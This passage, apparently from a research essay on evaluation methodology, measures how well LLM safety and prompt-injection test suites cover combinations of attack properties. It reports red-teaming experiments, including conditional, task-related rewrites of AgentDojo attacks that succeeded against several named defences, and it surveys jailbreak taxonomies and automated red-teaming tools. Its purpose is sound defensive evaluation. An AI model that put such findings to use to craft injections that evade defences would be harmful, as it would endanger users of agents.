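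Serra and colleagues show that one impossible pair can imply others. If no test can have property A without property B, or B without C, then no test can have A without C either, and evaluators who leave that pair in the denominator can never reach 100%. If one value of a property is impossible altogether, evaluators should drop that axis. For example, if the user sees everything the assistant reads, no injection is hidden, so eight axes and 112 pairs remain. Serra and colleagues also note that finding the smallest suite is easy for two-valued axes but becomes computationally hard once some pairs are impossible.

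A small covering array also depends heavily on each test. Suppose a model refuses test 1 because encoded text makes it suspicious. The test still counts as covering 36 pairs, but the refusal is weak evidence about the 28 that do not involve encoding, since the model might have complied with a readable version. An evaluator can reduce the problem by building several different arrays, so that each pair is tested with different values of the other categories.

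### How many factors a software failure needs

Software testers accept small suites of this kind because of evidence from real failures. Kuhn and colleagues count how many conditions must hold at once to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the number is two, and any suite that covers all pairs will include that combination.

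Kuhn and colleagues draw on an earlier review of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices in the United States, of which 109 gave enough detail to count the conditions needed to trigger each fault. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected all but three of those 109 faults (97%), and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of failures. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. No failure in the browser, server or NASA reports needed more than six conditions.

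Pairs did less well in tests of planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where they exposed over 80% of two types of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that pairwise testing could identify between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the investigation. One medical-device error appeared only with a particular combination of dose, days elapsed, pump time and battery status.

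The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this research took place, calls the pattern the interaction rule. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, it therefore advises testing all combinations of four to six factors, not just pairs. For the nine prompt-injection properties, covering all four-way combinations takes at least 2⁴ = 16 tests, and covering all six-way combinations takes at least 64. Real suites need more than these minimums, but probably still fewer than the full 512.

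The rule summarises past failures, so it may not hold for a new kind of system. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that faults in train control software seemed to involve more factors than earlier studies had found. It tentatively concludes that even testing all four-way combinations might not give reasonable assurance for such software.

Kuhn and colleagues also attach two conditions to the rule, and language models meet neither well. The inputs should have a small set of separate values, as an oven's power setting does, but "role-play" covers an unlimited number of prompts. The software's behaviour should not depend on complex sequences of events, but in a long conversation the order of the messages can matter.

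### ASTRAL's three axes

Ugarte and colleagues brought this method to safety testing. Their tool, ASTRAL, uses a language model to write a set number of prompts for each combination of risk category, writing style and persuasion technique. Ugarte and colleagues guide the model with 20 earlier prompts per risk category that had drawn unsafe responses, and three examples of each style and technique.

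The tool can select combinations so that every pair appears, but the evaluation used the full grid of 420 cells, with three prompts in each. The three axes have 14, 6 and 5 categories, which gives 84 + 70 + 30 = 184 pairs. Covering them all takes at least 84 tests, one for each combination of risk category and style. Those 84 are enough if the evaluators cycle through the five persuasion techniques across the styles, starting one technique later for each new risk category. The suite would then have 100% pairwise coverage and 20% cell coverage.

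With the same 1,260 prompts, evaluators could write 15 for each of the 84 combinations in the pairwise suite. If a model passed all 15, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that combination would be 18%, compared with 63% if it passed three out of three. However, the other 336 combinations would not be tested at all. The pairwise suite is better if most failures come from one or two of the properties, and the full grid is better if many need a specific combination of all three.

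Ugarte and colleagues suggest adding language as an axis. Ten languages would increase the full grid from 420 to 4,200 cells and the number of pairs from 184 to 434, but 140 tests could cover every pair.

ASTRAL's results do not show whether a full grid or a pairwise suite finds more unsafe responses. On models from 2024 or earlier, ASTRAL drew nearly twice as many unsafe responses as the same number of prompts from BeaverTails, an existing dataset. But the BeaverTails prompts had no planned variety of style or persuasion, and ASTRAL's prompt writer had examples that had already worked. A fair test of the third axis would compare the full grid with a pairwise suite by the same writer.

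In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should stop trying to fill such grids. Eight properties with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each. Their tool starts with random combinations, keeps the ones that draw the worst responses, and recombines their categories. Across a safety task and two car-navigation assistants, it found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, including ASTRAL on the safety task. This is good evidence that the search finds failures efficiently, but weaker evidence that it covers a broad range of combinations, because a search can raise its count by returning to combinations that have already produced failures.

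### Untested pairs in nine benchmarks

Chang and colleagues used pairwise coverage to audit nine benchmarks for prompt injection. The benchmarks included general ones, such as AgentDojo, and specialised ones, such as StepJack, which splits attacks across several pieces of content, and Trojan Hippo, which plants instructions in an agent's memory. A pair counted as covered if at least one benchmark contained it.

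| Type of pair | Pairs | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Two rarer values | 36 | 15 (41.7%) |
| All other pairs | 108 | 4 (3.7%) |
| Total | 144 | 19 (13.2%) |

Together, the benchmarks covered individual categories broadly, so measuring only single categories would have hidden most of this gap. Rare values such as hidden text, conditional instructions and changes to memory appear mainly in benchmarks that specialise in one of them. StepJack and Trojan Hippo can each fill a gap on one axis even if no test combines the two. Rare values usually take more work to build into a test, or need a system with particular features. Chang and colleagues point out that being rarer does not make them harder to detect.

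The 13.2% figure understates how much of the full grid is empty. If every two pairs in a set share a category, the set has at most eight pairs, because each category can pair with the rarer values of only eight other axes. The 15 untested pairs must therefore include two with no category in common. Every cell that contains an untested pair is empty, and each of these two pairs appears in a quarter of the 512 cells. Allowing for overlap, at least 224 cells (7/16, or 44%) are empty across all nine benchmarks, and the real number is probably much higher.

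Several labelling decisions affect these counts. Chang and colleagues treat tests that need decoding as a special case, since anyone can produce them by encoding existing attacks. If they counted pairs as covered for that reason alone, the benchmarks contain tests for fewer than 125 pairs. AgentDojo and one other benchmark also lack trust labels, so they can't cover any pair that involves trust.

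A large test suite can still cover few combinations. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 unique attacks, but Chang and colleagues labelled it by its four scenarios, so it can fill at most four of the 512 cells. This may understate its coverage, because competitors in the same scenario wrote very different attacks, many of them obfuscated. Labelling each submission could show more variety on some axes, though the attackers' goals would still come from four scenarios.

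For three of the properties, the label records what the attacker intended. An injection meant to leave the user's task intact counts as task-preserving even if the agent then fails at the task. If the label depended on the outcome, a weak agent's failures would change task-preserving tests to task-disrupting ones, and the benchmark's coverage would vary with the agent.

Filling the whole grid once is feasible at this scale. Chang and colleagues wrote a demonstration for an email assistant with 512 examples, one for each combination. Used as a test suite, these examples would have 100% coverage by every measure above, but only one test per cell.

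### Forty rewritten attacks

Chang and colleagues also tested whether new combinations would expose failures that an existing benchmark missed. They took all 40 user tasks from Workspace, one of AgentDojo's four environments, and picked one attack at random for each. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then rewrote each case so that the attack combined three properties: it was conditional, it was related to the user's task, and it changed only the content of the agent's actions or replies. The model could change both the injected text and the user's task.

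An automated labeller checked whether each new case had the requested properties. It accepted 35 of the 40 on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts. Chang and colleagues chose the three properties because Workspace could support them without changes to the agent's memory or trusted sources, so the gap they tested may not be the most important one.

The main model was GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost model, tested alone and with four defences. The tests also included SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each success rate, assuming the 40 cases were a random sample.

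| Configuration | Original cases | Rewritten cases | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no defence | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 7% to 33% |
| Luna with CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0% to 13% |
| Luna with MELON, which reruns the task with the request masked | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 9% to 36% |
| Luna with a DeBERTa detector, a small classifier | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 2% to 20% |
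| Luna with PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove injections | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 2% to 20% |
| SecAlign-70B | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 7% to 33% |

The difference between the original and rewritten cases is unlikely to be luck. Each rewritten case is paired with its original, and for Luna without a defence the outcome differed in seven of the 40 pairs. In all seven, only the rewritten attack succeeded. If rewriting made no difference, all seven would go the same way only one time in 64. Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because none of the original attacks worked on it, so the number of successes could only stay the same or rise. But successful attacks also rose from zero to seven on SecAlign, which they had included for a different reason.

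The sample is too small to rank the defences. MELON's result is one case worse than no defence, and PromptArmor's is four cases better. CaMeL did best against the attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks with it. The DeBERTa detector and PromptArmor had the same attack success rate, but the agent completed 40% of the tasks with the detector and 90% with PromptArmor.

The experiment also doesn't show how many properties a failure needs, because Chang and colleagues changed all three at once. One property alone might have caused all seven failures, in which case a suite with full single-category coverage could have found them. The three properties allow 2³ = 8 versions of each case, and Chang and colleagues ran two. Running all eight would take 320 tests per configuration and would show whether the failures came from single properties, pairs or only the full triple. Part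 of the gap could also have come from the attacks' goals, since changing only the content of a reply may be easier than achieving the original attack's goal.

### Whether pairs are enough for models

Breaking down known safety failures in this way would give direct evidence of how many factors it takes to cause one. The closest large experiments are on ordinary errors, and their results disagree.

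Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (*TESTIFAI*, 2026) studied classifiers on four image tasks and one language task. They applied changes such as blur or added brightness to the inputs and measured the share that the model still classified correctly. If the changes act independently, the shares multiply, so a model that is right 90% of the time under one change and 80% under another should be right 72% of the time under both. The changes often don't act independently, so they trained a second model on the results of tests with one or two changes to predict the results for three or four. The error in the average prediction was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifier.

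This supports using small combinations to estimate average performance, but an average can conceal failures on particular requests, which a safety evaluator also needs to know about. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) examined this problem directly with models that answer questions about images. It applied five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the text, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question had one clean version, 40 versions with a single change, and 400 with a change to both the image and the text. Four models produced 2.6 million responses to 1,500 questions.

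Wan and Wang then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in the clean version and in all 40 single-change versions. Testing single categories alone would have found no failures on them. The table shows the results for two Qwen models on these questions in the 400 combined versions.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed all single-change tests | 540 | 658 |
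| Share of all combined tests that failed | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Questions with at least one failure | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Questions that passed the 25 strongest combinations but failed another | 14.1% | 11.4% |

Fewer than one combined test in a hundred failed, but more than a quarter of the questions had at least one failure. In one case, a model gave the correct colour when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the text was slightly garbled, but gave a different colour when both changes were made together. It had passed all 40 tests with a single change and all 25 tests with the strongest combinations.

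Most of these failures were real. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests for the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passed tests failed on the rerun. Reviewers also checked 71 failures by hand and upheld 57 after settling disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format.

They also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. One was a pairwise covering array over four axes: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change. Another ran the strongest combinations first. A third followed an order learned from the other three models' failures on different images.

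| Share of questions with a failure that 25 tests found | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest combinations first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays contained all 121 pairs of categories from the four axes, but on average they missed more than two-fifths of the questions with a failure. The 25 strongest combinations contain only 46 of those pairs (38%), yet testing them first found more failures than the best of the 64 arrays. In this experiment, choosing combinations for pairwise coverage worked better than choosing them at random, but pairwise coverage was a poor guide to which of two planned suites would find more failures.

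The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the changes were accidental noise rather than attempts to get round safety training. The gap may be quite different in size for safety tests. The learned order also suits only developers who already have complete results for earlier models, since collecting them from scratch for three other models would take over 300,000 calls.

In Wan and Wang's data, pairwise coverage also depends heavily on how the axes are defined. If the kind of change and its strength are separate axes, 25 tests can cover 100% of the pairs. If "light blur" and "heavy blur" are instead two categories on a single image axis, there are 20 image categories and 20 text categories, so the same 25 tests cover 25 of 400 pairs, or about 6%.

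## How finely the cells are divided

Category width affects cell coverage as strongly as it affected the pairwise coverage of Wan and Wang's 25 tests. Under the fourth premise, a cell should be narrow enough that the model behaves similarly on the prompts in it. Several of the grids described so far take their categories, and therefore the width of those categories, from a list of security threats or a safety classifier.

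### Random prompts on grids of different sizes

Suppose a suite has 100 prompts and each lands in a random cell, with every cell equally likely. The coverage depends heavily on the number of cells:

| Cells in the grid | Average prompts per cell | Expected coverage | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |

With *K* cells, a prompt lands in a particular cell with probability 1/*K* and misses it with probability 1 − 1/*K*. All *n* prompts miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*. The chance that the cell holds at least one prompt is what remains, and because it is the same for every cell, it is also the expected share of filled cells:

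expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*

With 100 prompts and 100 cells, about 95% of random suites fill between 57 and 69 cells. Filling all 100 by chance takes 519 prompts on average, because the last few empty cells are hard to hit.

Random placement gives a baseline for judging a reported coverage figure. Ugarte and colleagues planned their 1,260 prompts so that each of their 420 cells received three. The same number of prompts placed at random would put at least one in about 95% of the cells, so if one prompt is enough to cover a cell, planning adds only five percentage points. If a cell needs three prompts, random placement would cover only 58% of the cells, and planning adds 42 points.

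Real prompts cluster. If cell *i* receives each prompt with probability *p*ᵢ, the formula becomes an average over the cells:

expected coverage = average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n* over all *K* cells

Expected coverage is highest when a prompt is equally likely to fall in any cell. If 80% of the prompts fall in 20 of the 100 cells, the expected coverage of a 100-prompt suite drops from 63% to 37%.

The 507 attack types that Iyer and colleagues placed in their 24 cells are spread unevenly, with 377 in one row. A hundred attacks drawn at random from these types, with repeats allowed, would cover about 14 cells (60%), compared with 99% if the types were spread evenly. Five cells contain no types, so no draw could cover more than 19. The 60% is more than twice the 25% that the three public suites cover with many more tests, which suggests that the suites' designers chose from a narrower range of attacks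 than researchers have described.

### Splitting and merging categories

Iyer and colleagues argue that cell size does not affect their main finding. They write that merging technique columns would raise the 25% figure but could not fill the service-disruption row, and that splitting rows or columns "can only decrease" the figure. The claim about splitting is wrong in general, as their own grid shows.

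The row for attacks that bypass safety training is the best covered, with four of its six cells filled. Two more cells are filled elsewhere in the grid. Suppose that evaluators split this row into *k* rows and that the suites cover each new row in the same four columns. The grid then has *k* + 3 rows of six cells, and

coverage = (4*k* + 2) ÷ (6*k* + 18)

At *k* = 1 this is the original 25%. At *k* = 7 it is 50%, and it approaches 67%, the row's own coverage, as *k* grows. Other splits have different effects:

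| Change to the grid | Filled ÷ counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 ÷ 24 | 25% |
| Safety-bypass row split into two, both covered as before | 10 ÷ 30 | 33% |
| Safety-bypass row split into seven, all covered as before | 30 ÷ 60 | 50% |
| Indirect-injection column split into three, all covered as before | 10 ÷ 32 | 31% |
| Obfuscation column split into three, all covered as before | 8 ÷ 32 | 25% |
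| Service-disruption row split into three | 6 ÷ 36 | 17% |

A split raises coverage when the increase in filled cells, divided by the increase in total cells, is greater than the current coverage. In the table, each extra safety-bypass row adds six cells and fills four (67%), so coverage rises. Each extra obfuscation column adds four cells and fills one (25%), which matches the current coverage, so coverage doesn't change. Iyer and colleagues' claim does hold if evaluators split every cell in the same way, as they do when they add an axis.

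The effect also depends on which property evaluators use to split the row. HarmBench runs its text-based attacks on hundreds of harmful requests, so if evaluators split the safety-bypass row into seven kinds of harm, those attacks would probably fill most of the new cells in their three columns. The cross-modal column is less certain because HarmBench tests those methods on a separate set of 110 requests. If the text-based attacks filled all their new cells and the cross-modal tests filled only one of seven, coverage would be 24 of 60 cells, or 40%. If evaluators instead split the row into seven languages and every HarmBench test were in English, the suites would fill 6 of 60 cells, or 10%.

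Under a stricter rule, where a cell needs several methods to count as filled, splitting a cell can reduce the number of filled cells. HarmBench has exactly five persuasion methods, the audit's minimum for full coverage. Dividing persuasion attacks into two kinds would leave at least one kind, and probably both, with fewer than five methods.

Merging categories can also move the coverage figure in either direction. If evaluators merged persuasion with obfuscation and counted only full coverage, the figure would fall from 4 of 24 cells (17%) to 3 of 20 (15%), because two filled cells would become one. Merging service disruption with system hijacking would raise the audit's 25% to 6 of 18 cells (33%). It would also remove the only empty row from the grid, although the suites would still not test service disruption.

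The finding that no suite tests service disruption holds for every split in the table, as it did in the earlier recounts with different axes. The percentage changes with the split, so a reader given 17%, 25% or 50% cannot tell that all three describe the same tests. Publishing the list of empty cells along with the percentage solves most of this problem and lets readers see whether a merge has hidden a gap.

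### What a broad cell hides

A filled cell can contain a large amount of untested material. The audit places each of HarmBench's methods under an attack type, so the number of methods limits how many of a cell's types the suite can reach:

| Safety-bypass cell | Attack types in the cell | HarmBench methods | Largest possible share of types tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | 78 | 3 | 4% |
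| Persuasion | 108 | 5 | 5% |
| Obfuscation | 125 | 10 | 8% |
| Cross-modal | 53 | 2 | 4% |

The audit counts the persuasion and obfuscation cells as fully covered. Whether testing 5% or 8% of the types is enough depends on how similar the types are. A model that resists one form of encoding may well resist several others, but the audit has no data on this.

Some of the 507 types are still broad. Iyer and colleagues report 60 "catch-all" leaves, each holding at least ten distinct attacks. The largest, for images altered to mislead a model, holds 126 attacks, about 5% of all those the team classified. They recommend dividing it into four kinds: alterations calculated from the model's gradients (which show how each pixel affects the output), alterations made with image generators called diffusion models, patches added to part of an image, and text drawn as an image. HarmBench's two cross-modal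 methods appear to match the last two. HarmBench also has a gradient-based method, which the audit counts as obfuscation. If so, dividing the leaf would turn one filled leaf into four, with two or three filled.

The 126 attacks may exploit fewer than 126 different weaknesses, since researchers often publish small variations on a known method. Another catch-all leaf holds 67 attacks that all derive from one technique for finding effective strings of characters. A model that resists the original technique may resist most of them. Counting attacks shows which cells might be too broad, but evaluators have to run several attacks from a cell to find out whether it is.

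The team also points out that splitting the largest catch-all leaves would not change the figure of 6 of 24 cells, because the new leaves would stay in the same cells. They present this as a sign that the result is robust. For the same reason, the grid cannot distinguish a suite with one kind of altered image from a suite with all four.

People and models agree less about where an attack belongs when the categories are narrower. The table adds agreement rates for broader and narrower categories to the rates given earlier for the audit's 24 cells.

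| Level | Number of categories | Experts agreed | Models agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target rows | 4 | – | 94.5% |
| Grid cells | 24 | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Attack types | 507 | 70.4% | 63.0% |

The experts disagreed about the attack type in 34 cases, mostly over how specific the category should be. In 29 of those cases, one expert accepted the pipeline's category and the other wanted a more specific one in the same branch.

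Risk categories raise the same issue. The AIR taxonomy arranges AI risks in levels from broad to specific. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) counts 43 categories at the third level and 314 at the fourth, or about seven fourth-level categories for each third-level one. A suite with one prompt for each third-level category covers all 43 of them but at most 14% of the fourth-level categories. A hundred prompts spread uniformly at random would cover about 90% of the third-level categories and 27% of the fourth-level ones.

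Broad categories also average out differences in the attack success rate. If a model gives an unsafe response to 90% of the prompts in one of seven equally tested level-4 categories and to none in the other six, the level-3 success rate is 13%.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that even the 314 level-4 categories are too broad for a model to respond similarly to all the prompts in one. They compared two suites that each cover every category. AIR-Bench is a fixed set of prompts curated by people. The other suite came from AutoRedTeamer, an automated system that writes prompts from a category's name, then revises or replaces the ones that fail. Against Llama-3-Instruct-8B, a 2024 model, the attack success rate was 21% for AIR-Bench and 90% for AutoRedTeamer.

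AutoRedTeamer's higher figure is not surprising, because it adapted its prompts to the model and AIR-Bench did not. But both suites have full coverage at both levels, and an evaluator who assumed that any prompt could represent its category would have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The AIR grid has only a risk axis, so a plain request and a carefully disguised one fall into the same cell. An axis for attack style might separate them, but more risk categories would not.

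### What finer grids do to a search

In quality-diversity research, the number of cells in an archive is called its resolution. The features are often continuous, such as a robot's speed, so researchers have to choose where each cell begins and ends. Changing the resolution also changes the search, because algorithms such as MAP-Elites produce new solutions by altering stored ones.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, ran three algorithms on two grids of different resolution. The task was a mathematical benchmark with 1,000 parameters and two features whose extreme values are hard to reach. The algorithms were MAP-Elites; MAP-Elites (line), which also moves each new solution along the line between two stored ones; and CMA-ME, which adapts the size and direction of its steps to the improvements they make to the archive. The table shows coverage after 10,000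 iterations, with the approximate number of filled cells in brackets.

| Algorithm | 100 × 100 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.17% (117) | 2.86% (7,150) |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 14.32% (1,432) | 5.82% (14,550) |
| CMA-ME | 1.21% (121) | 7.74% (19,350) |

The finer grid raised coverage for MAP-Elites and CMA-ME and lowered it for the line variant. CMA-ME was ahead on the fine grid, although the line variant had been far ahead on the coarse one.

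Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the gains to how the algorithms move. On a coarse grid, a slightly altered solution usually falls in the same cell as its parent, and the archive keeps it only if it is better. On a fine grid, it often falls in a new cell and becomes a starting point for the next step. CMA-ME also restarts from a random stored solution whenever a whole batch leaves the archive unchanged, and it restarted less often on the fine grid.

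For a fixed set of solutions, dividing every cell into equal parts cannot raise coverage. If the 100 × 100 and 500 × 500 grids have the same outer boundaries, each cell of the coarse grid contains 25 cells of the fine one. The CMA-ME solutions that filled 7.74% of the fine grid would therefore fill at least 7.74% of the coarse grid, compared with the 1.21% that CMA-ME reached when it searched on the coarse grid. So CMA-ME, like MAP-Elites, spread further when it searched on the fine grid. The line variant's coverage fell on the fine grid, but this may be only because the cells are smaller. It filled ten times as many cells on a grid with 25 times as many, and those solutions could cover anywhere from 6% to 100% of the coarse grid.

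In *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023) compared algorithms at 25 grid resolutions, using the QD-score divided by the number of cells. CMA-ME again did worse on coarse grids. MAP-Elites now did worse on fine grids, which they attribute to its having more stored solutions to work on. So the earlier gain for MAP-Elites doesn't hold in general. This setting was evidently easier, since MAP-Elites covered 51% of a 100 × 100 grid on the same type of benchmark.

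They also designed an algorithm, CMA-MAE, whose performance did not change with the resolution. Each cell has a threshold that a new solution must beat, and the threshold rises gradually as solutions arrive. On a finer grid each cell receives fewer solutions, so its threshold has to rise faster. If α₁ is the rate on the first grid and the second has *r* times as many cells, the matching rate is

α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)^*r*

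For a rate of 0.01 and four times as many cells, this gives 0.039. The adjustment makes the search equally effective on both grids, but it doesn't determine which grid describes the solutions better.

Automated red-teaming searches also build on stored prompts, so their results may depend on resolution. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on one grid of 154 cells, and the methods could rank differently on a grid of 40 or 1,000 cells. Rerunning the comparison at two or three resolutions would test this directly.

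In *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*, Samuelsen and Glette (2018) examined much smaller grids. They used MAP-Elites to find ways for four simulated robots to walk, and sorted these by turning rate and forward speed into grids of 5 × 5, 7 × 7 or 9 × 9 cells. Every run had 20,000 trials, or 800 per cell on the smallest grid and about 250 on the largest. One run beat another if it was at least as good on both coverage and average quality and better on one. Runs on the 5 × 5 grid beat runs on the 9 × 9 grid 26 percentage points more often than they lost to them, though one robot had especially poor coverage on the 5 × 5 grid.

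The cells in grids of these sizes do not fit inside one another, so changing the grid size can raise or lower coverage even when the solutions stay the same. Suppose two prompts have lengths of 10% and 40% of the permitted maximum. On an axis with two equal parts, both fall in the lower half, so coverage is 50%. On an axis with three equal parts, they fall in different parts, so coverage is 67%. The same can happen on any axis that divides a continuous quantity, including the prompt-length axis in one of the Rainbow Teaming grids.

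The highest possible coverage can also depend on the size of the cells. One of Fontaine and Nikolaidis's benchmarks sorts the positions of a robot arm by where its hand ends up. The area the hand can reach is a circle that fills 78.5% of a square grid. On a 100 × 100 grid, 80.24% of the cells overlap the circle. This is higher than 78.5% because a cell counts even if the hand can reach only a corner of it. The share rises to 88% on a 10 × 10 grid and 100% on a 2 × 2 grid. Similarly, a broad safety category can count as possible to test when most of what it describes is not, and only a finer division would show this.

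### Choosing a cell size

Evaluators can justify a cell size by whether the prompts in a cell succeed or fail together, or by how many tests they have the resources to run.

The first can be measured if each cell has several prompts. Evaluators take a prompt that drew an unsafe response and ask how often another prompt from the same cell drew one too. In the homogeneous classes that Hamlet and Taylor describe, the answer would be 100%. The first invented suite, with 80 prompts and 10 unsafe responses, shows how the figure changes with the grouping:

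| How the prompts are grouped | Groups with prompts | Chance that another prompt in the same group also drew an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| One group for the whole suite | 1 | 11% |
| By risk category | 4 | 14% |
| By attack style | 3 | 20% |
| By style and risk category | 8 | 22% |

Grouping by attack style nearly doubles the figure. Dividing the styles further by risk category adds only two percentage points, so the finer grid is hardly better than three broad cells for predicting this model's failures. All of these cells are very mixed, since about four in five of a failed prompt's neighbours were safe. An evaluator would need many more than 10 unsafe responses to draw a firm conclusion, and the result could differ for a model with different weaknesses.

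Samvelyan and colleagues tested 100 specific harmful behaviours. In the 41 behaviours where Llama Guard counted any success, an average of only 1.6 prompts in ten succeeded. Even a category as narrow as a single behaviour thus contained many prompts that failed and a few that worked. By this rough estimate, testing one prompt per behaviour would have missed most of the weaknesses.

The prompt budget also limits how finely the cells can be divided. Suppose evaluators can run 6,000 prompts and the model passes every one. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in each cell when the prompts are divided equally among the cells of four possible grids.

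| Grid | Cells | Prompts per cell | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR level 3 | 43 | 139 | 2% |
| AIR level 4 | 314 | 19 | 15% |
| AIR level 3 with ten attack styles | 430 | 13 | 21% |
| AIR level 4 with ten attack styles | 3,140 | 1 | 95% |

All four grids have 100% coverage under the one-prompt rule. The first two give nearly the same assurance about any single level-4 category, although the first looks much the most reassuring of the four. Its 2% figure bounds only the average failure rate over a whole level-3 category, and a 15% failure rate in one of seven level-4 categories adds only about two percentage points to that average.

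The 2% bound is more informative only if prompts from all seven level-4 categories behave alike, which evaluators can check in the data. They can include prompts from every level-4 category and report failure rates at level 3 unless failures concentrate in one part of a category. If they do, that part should have its own cell, and evaluators should measure its failure rate with new prompts, because a boundary drawn around known failures will make the rate inside it look too high and the rate outside it too low.

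## Weighting cells by risk

Sharing a prompt budget equally among the cells treats them all as equally important, and so does cell coverage. To test the fifth premise, that the cells carry the right weights, evaluators can replace the count of filled cells with a sum:

risk-weighted coverage = total weight of the filled cells ÷ total weight of all cells

weight of a cell = likelihood × severity

Likelihood is how often users send requests that belong in the cell, and severity is how much harm an unsafe response to one of those requests would do. Cell coverage uses the same formula with every weight set to 1, so evaluators who report it have also, perhaps unintentionally, chosen weights.

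The expected harm from a cell also depends on how often the model fails there. That rate is left out of the weight because the tests exist to measure it, and it is unknown for empty cells. The weights therefore describe the harm that would follow if the model failed equally often in every cell.

### Two suites on one grid

The invented grid below has ten cells. Likelihood is the number of requests per 100,000, and severity runs from 1 to 10, with a 10 counting as ten times as harmful as a 1. The weights add up to 100.

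| Cell | Likelihood | Severity | Weight | First suite | Second suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 40 | Empty | Filled |
| B | 15 | 2 | 30 | Filled | Filled |
| C | 5 | 4 | 20 | Empty | Empty |
| D, E and F | 2 each | 1 | 2 each | Filled | Empty |
| G, H, I and J | 1 each | 1 | 1 each | Filled | Empty |

The first suite fills eight of the ten cells, so its cell coverage is 80%. But the two empty cells account for 60% of the expected harm, so its risk-weighted coverage is 40%. The second suite fills only cells A and B, which gives it a cell coverage of 20%. But those two cells account for 70% of the expected harm, so its risk-weighted coverage is 70%.

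The second suite could consist of two prompts. Weighting accounts for how important a cell is but not for how thoroughly evaluators have tested it, so a weighted figure needs a fill rule just as an unweighted one does.

### Weighting by the number of known attacks

Iyer and colleagues calculated that the same three public suites cover 25% of cells, but about 80% when each cell is weighted by the number of attack types, or leaves, it holds in their taxonomy. The filled cells hold 409 of the 507 leaves. The four cells that HarmBench fills hold 364, the cell for hijacking by indirect injection holds 45, and the cell for information theft by indirect injection holds none.

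The 80% figure weights each cell by its number of leaves. A filled cell holds 68 leaves on average and an empty one holds 5.4, so the figure treats the tested cells as 12.5 times as important as the untested ones. Iyer and colleagues reject the figure because it confuses research attention with the importance of a threat. They argue that service disruption has few leaves because few researchers have studied it, and that a company facing attacks that run up its computing bill gains nothing from tests of other attacks, however many of them the literature describes.

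The leaf weights would also give developers little reason to close the gap. If a new suite tested all six techniques against service disruption, cell coverage would double to 12 of 24, but leaf-weighted coverage would rise only from 81% to 86%, because the whole row holds 27 leaves. Evaluators could delete every data-theft test from InjecAgent and AgentDojo without lowering the leaf-weighted figure, because those tests are in a cell with zero weight.

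Weights of this kind also change with researchers' interests. Attacks on safety training made up 92% of the distinct attacks described in the second half of 2023 and 74% of those described in the first half of 2026. If evaluators had used these shares as weights for the rows, the same suites' measured coverage would have fallen, and nobody could have told whether the cause was a change in attackers' behaviour or in what researchers chose to study.

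The objection to leaf weights is sound, but it doesn't show that equal weights are right. Iyer and colleagues defend the cell count by arguing that a threat model needs to cover structurally distinct kinds of attack. That justifies giving every kind some weight, but not giving service disruption exactly a quarter of the total, as four equal rows do.

### Where weights could come from

Developers can estimate a cell's likelihood most directly by sorting logged conversations into the grid and counting them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites Clio, a tool that gathers statistics on what people do with AI while protecting their privacy, and OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT. Both describe use in general, whereas a safety grid needs the frequency of harmful requests by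 type and style.

Logs are a poor guide to how often each kind of request occurs. A person who disguises a harmful request as fiction may also hide it from the classifier that sorts the log, so the styles that work best as disguises will be undercounted the most. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also warns that important groups of tasks may be sparse in deployment records and that privacy limits what developers can learn about particular users. The mix of prompts in a test suite doesn't show how common each kind of request is either. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a study of how harmful prompts and responses are, trained annotators wrote prompts to cover four kinds of harm at four levels of severity, so the proportions reflect the study's design rather than how common each harm is in ordinary traffic.

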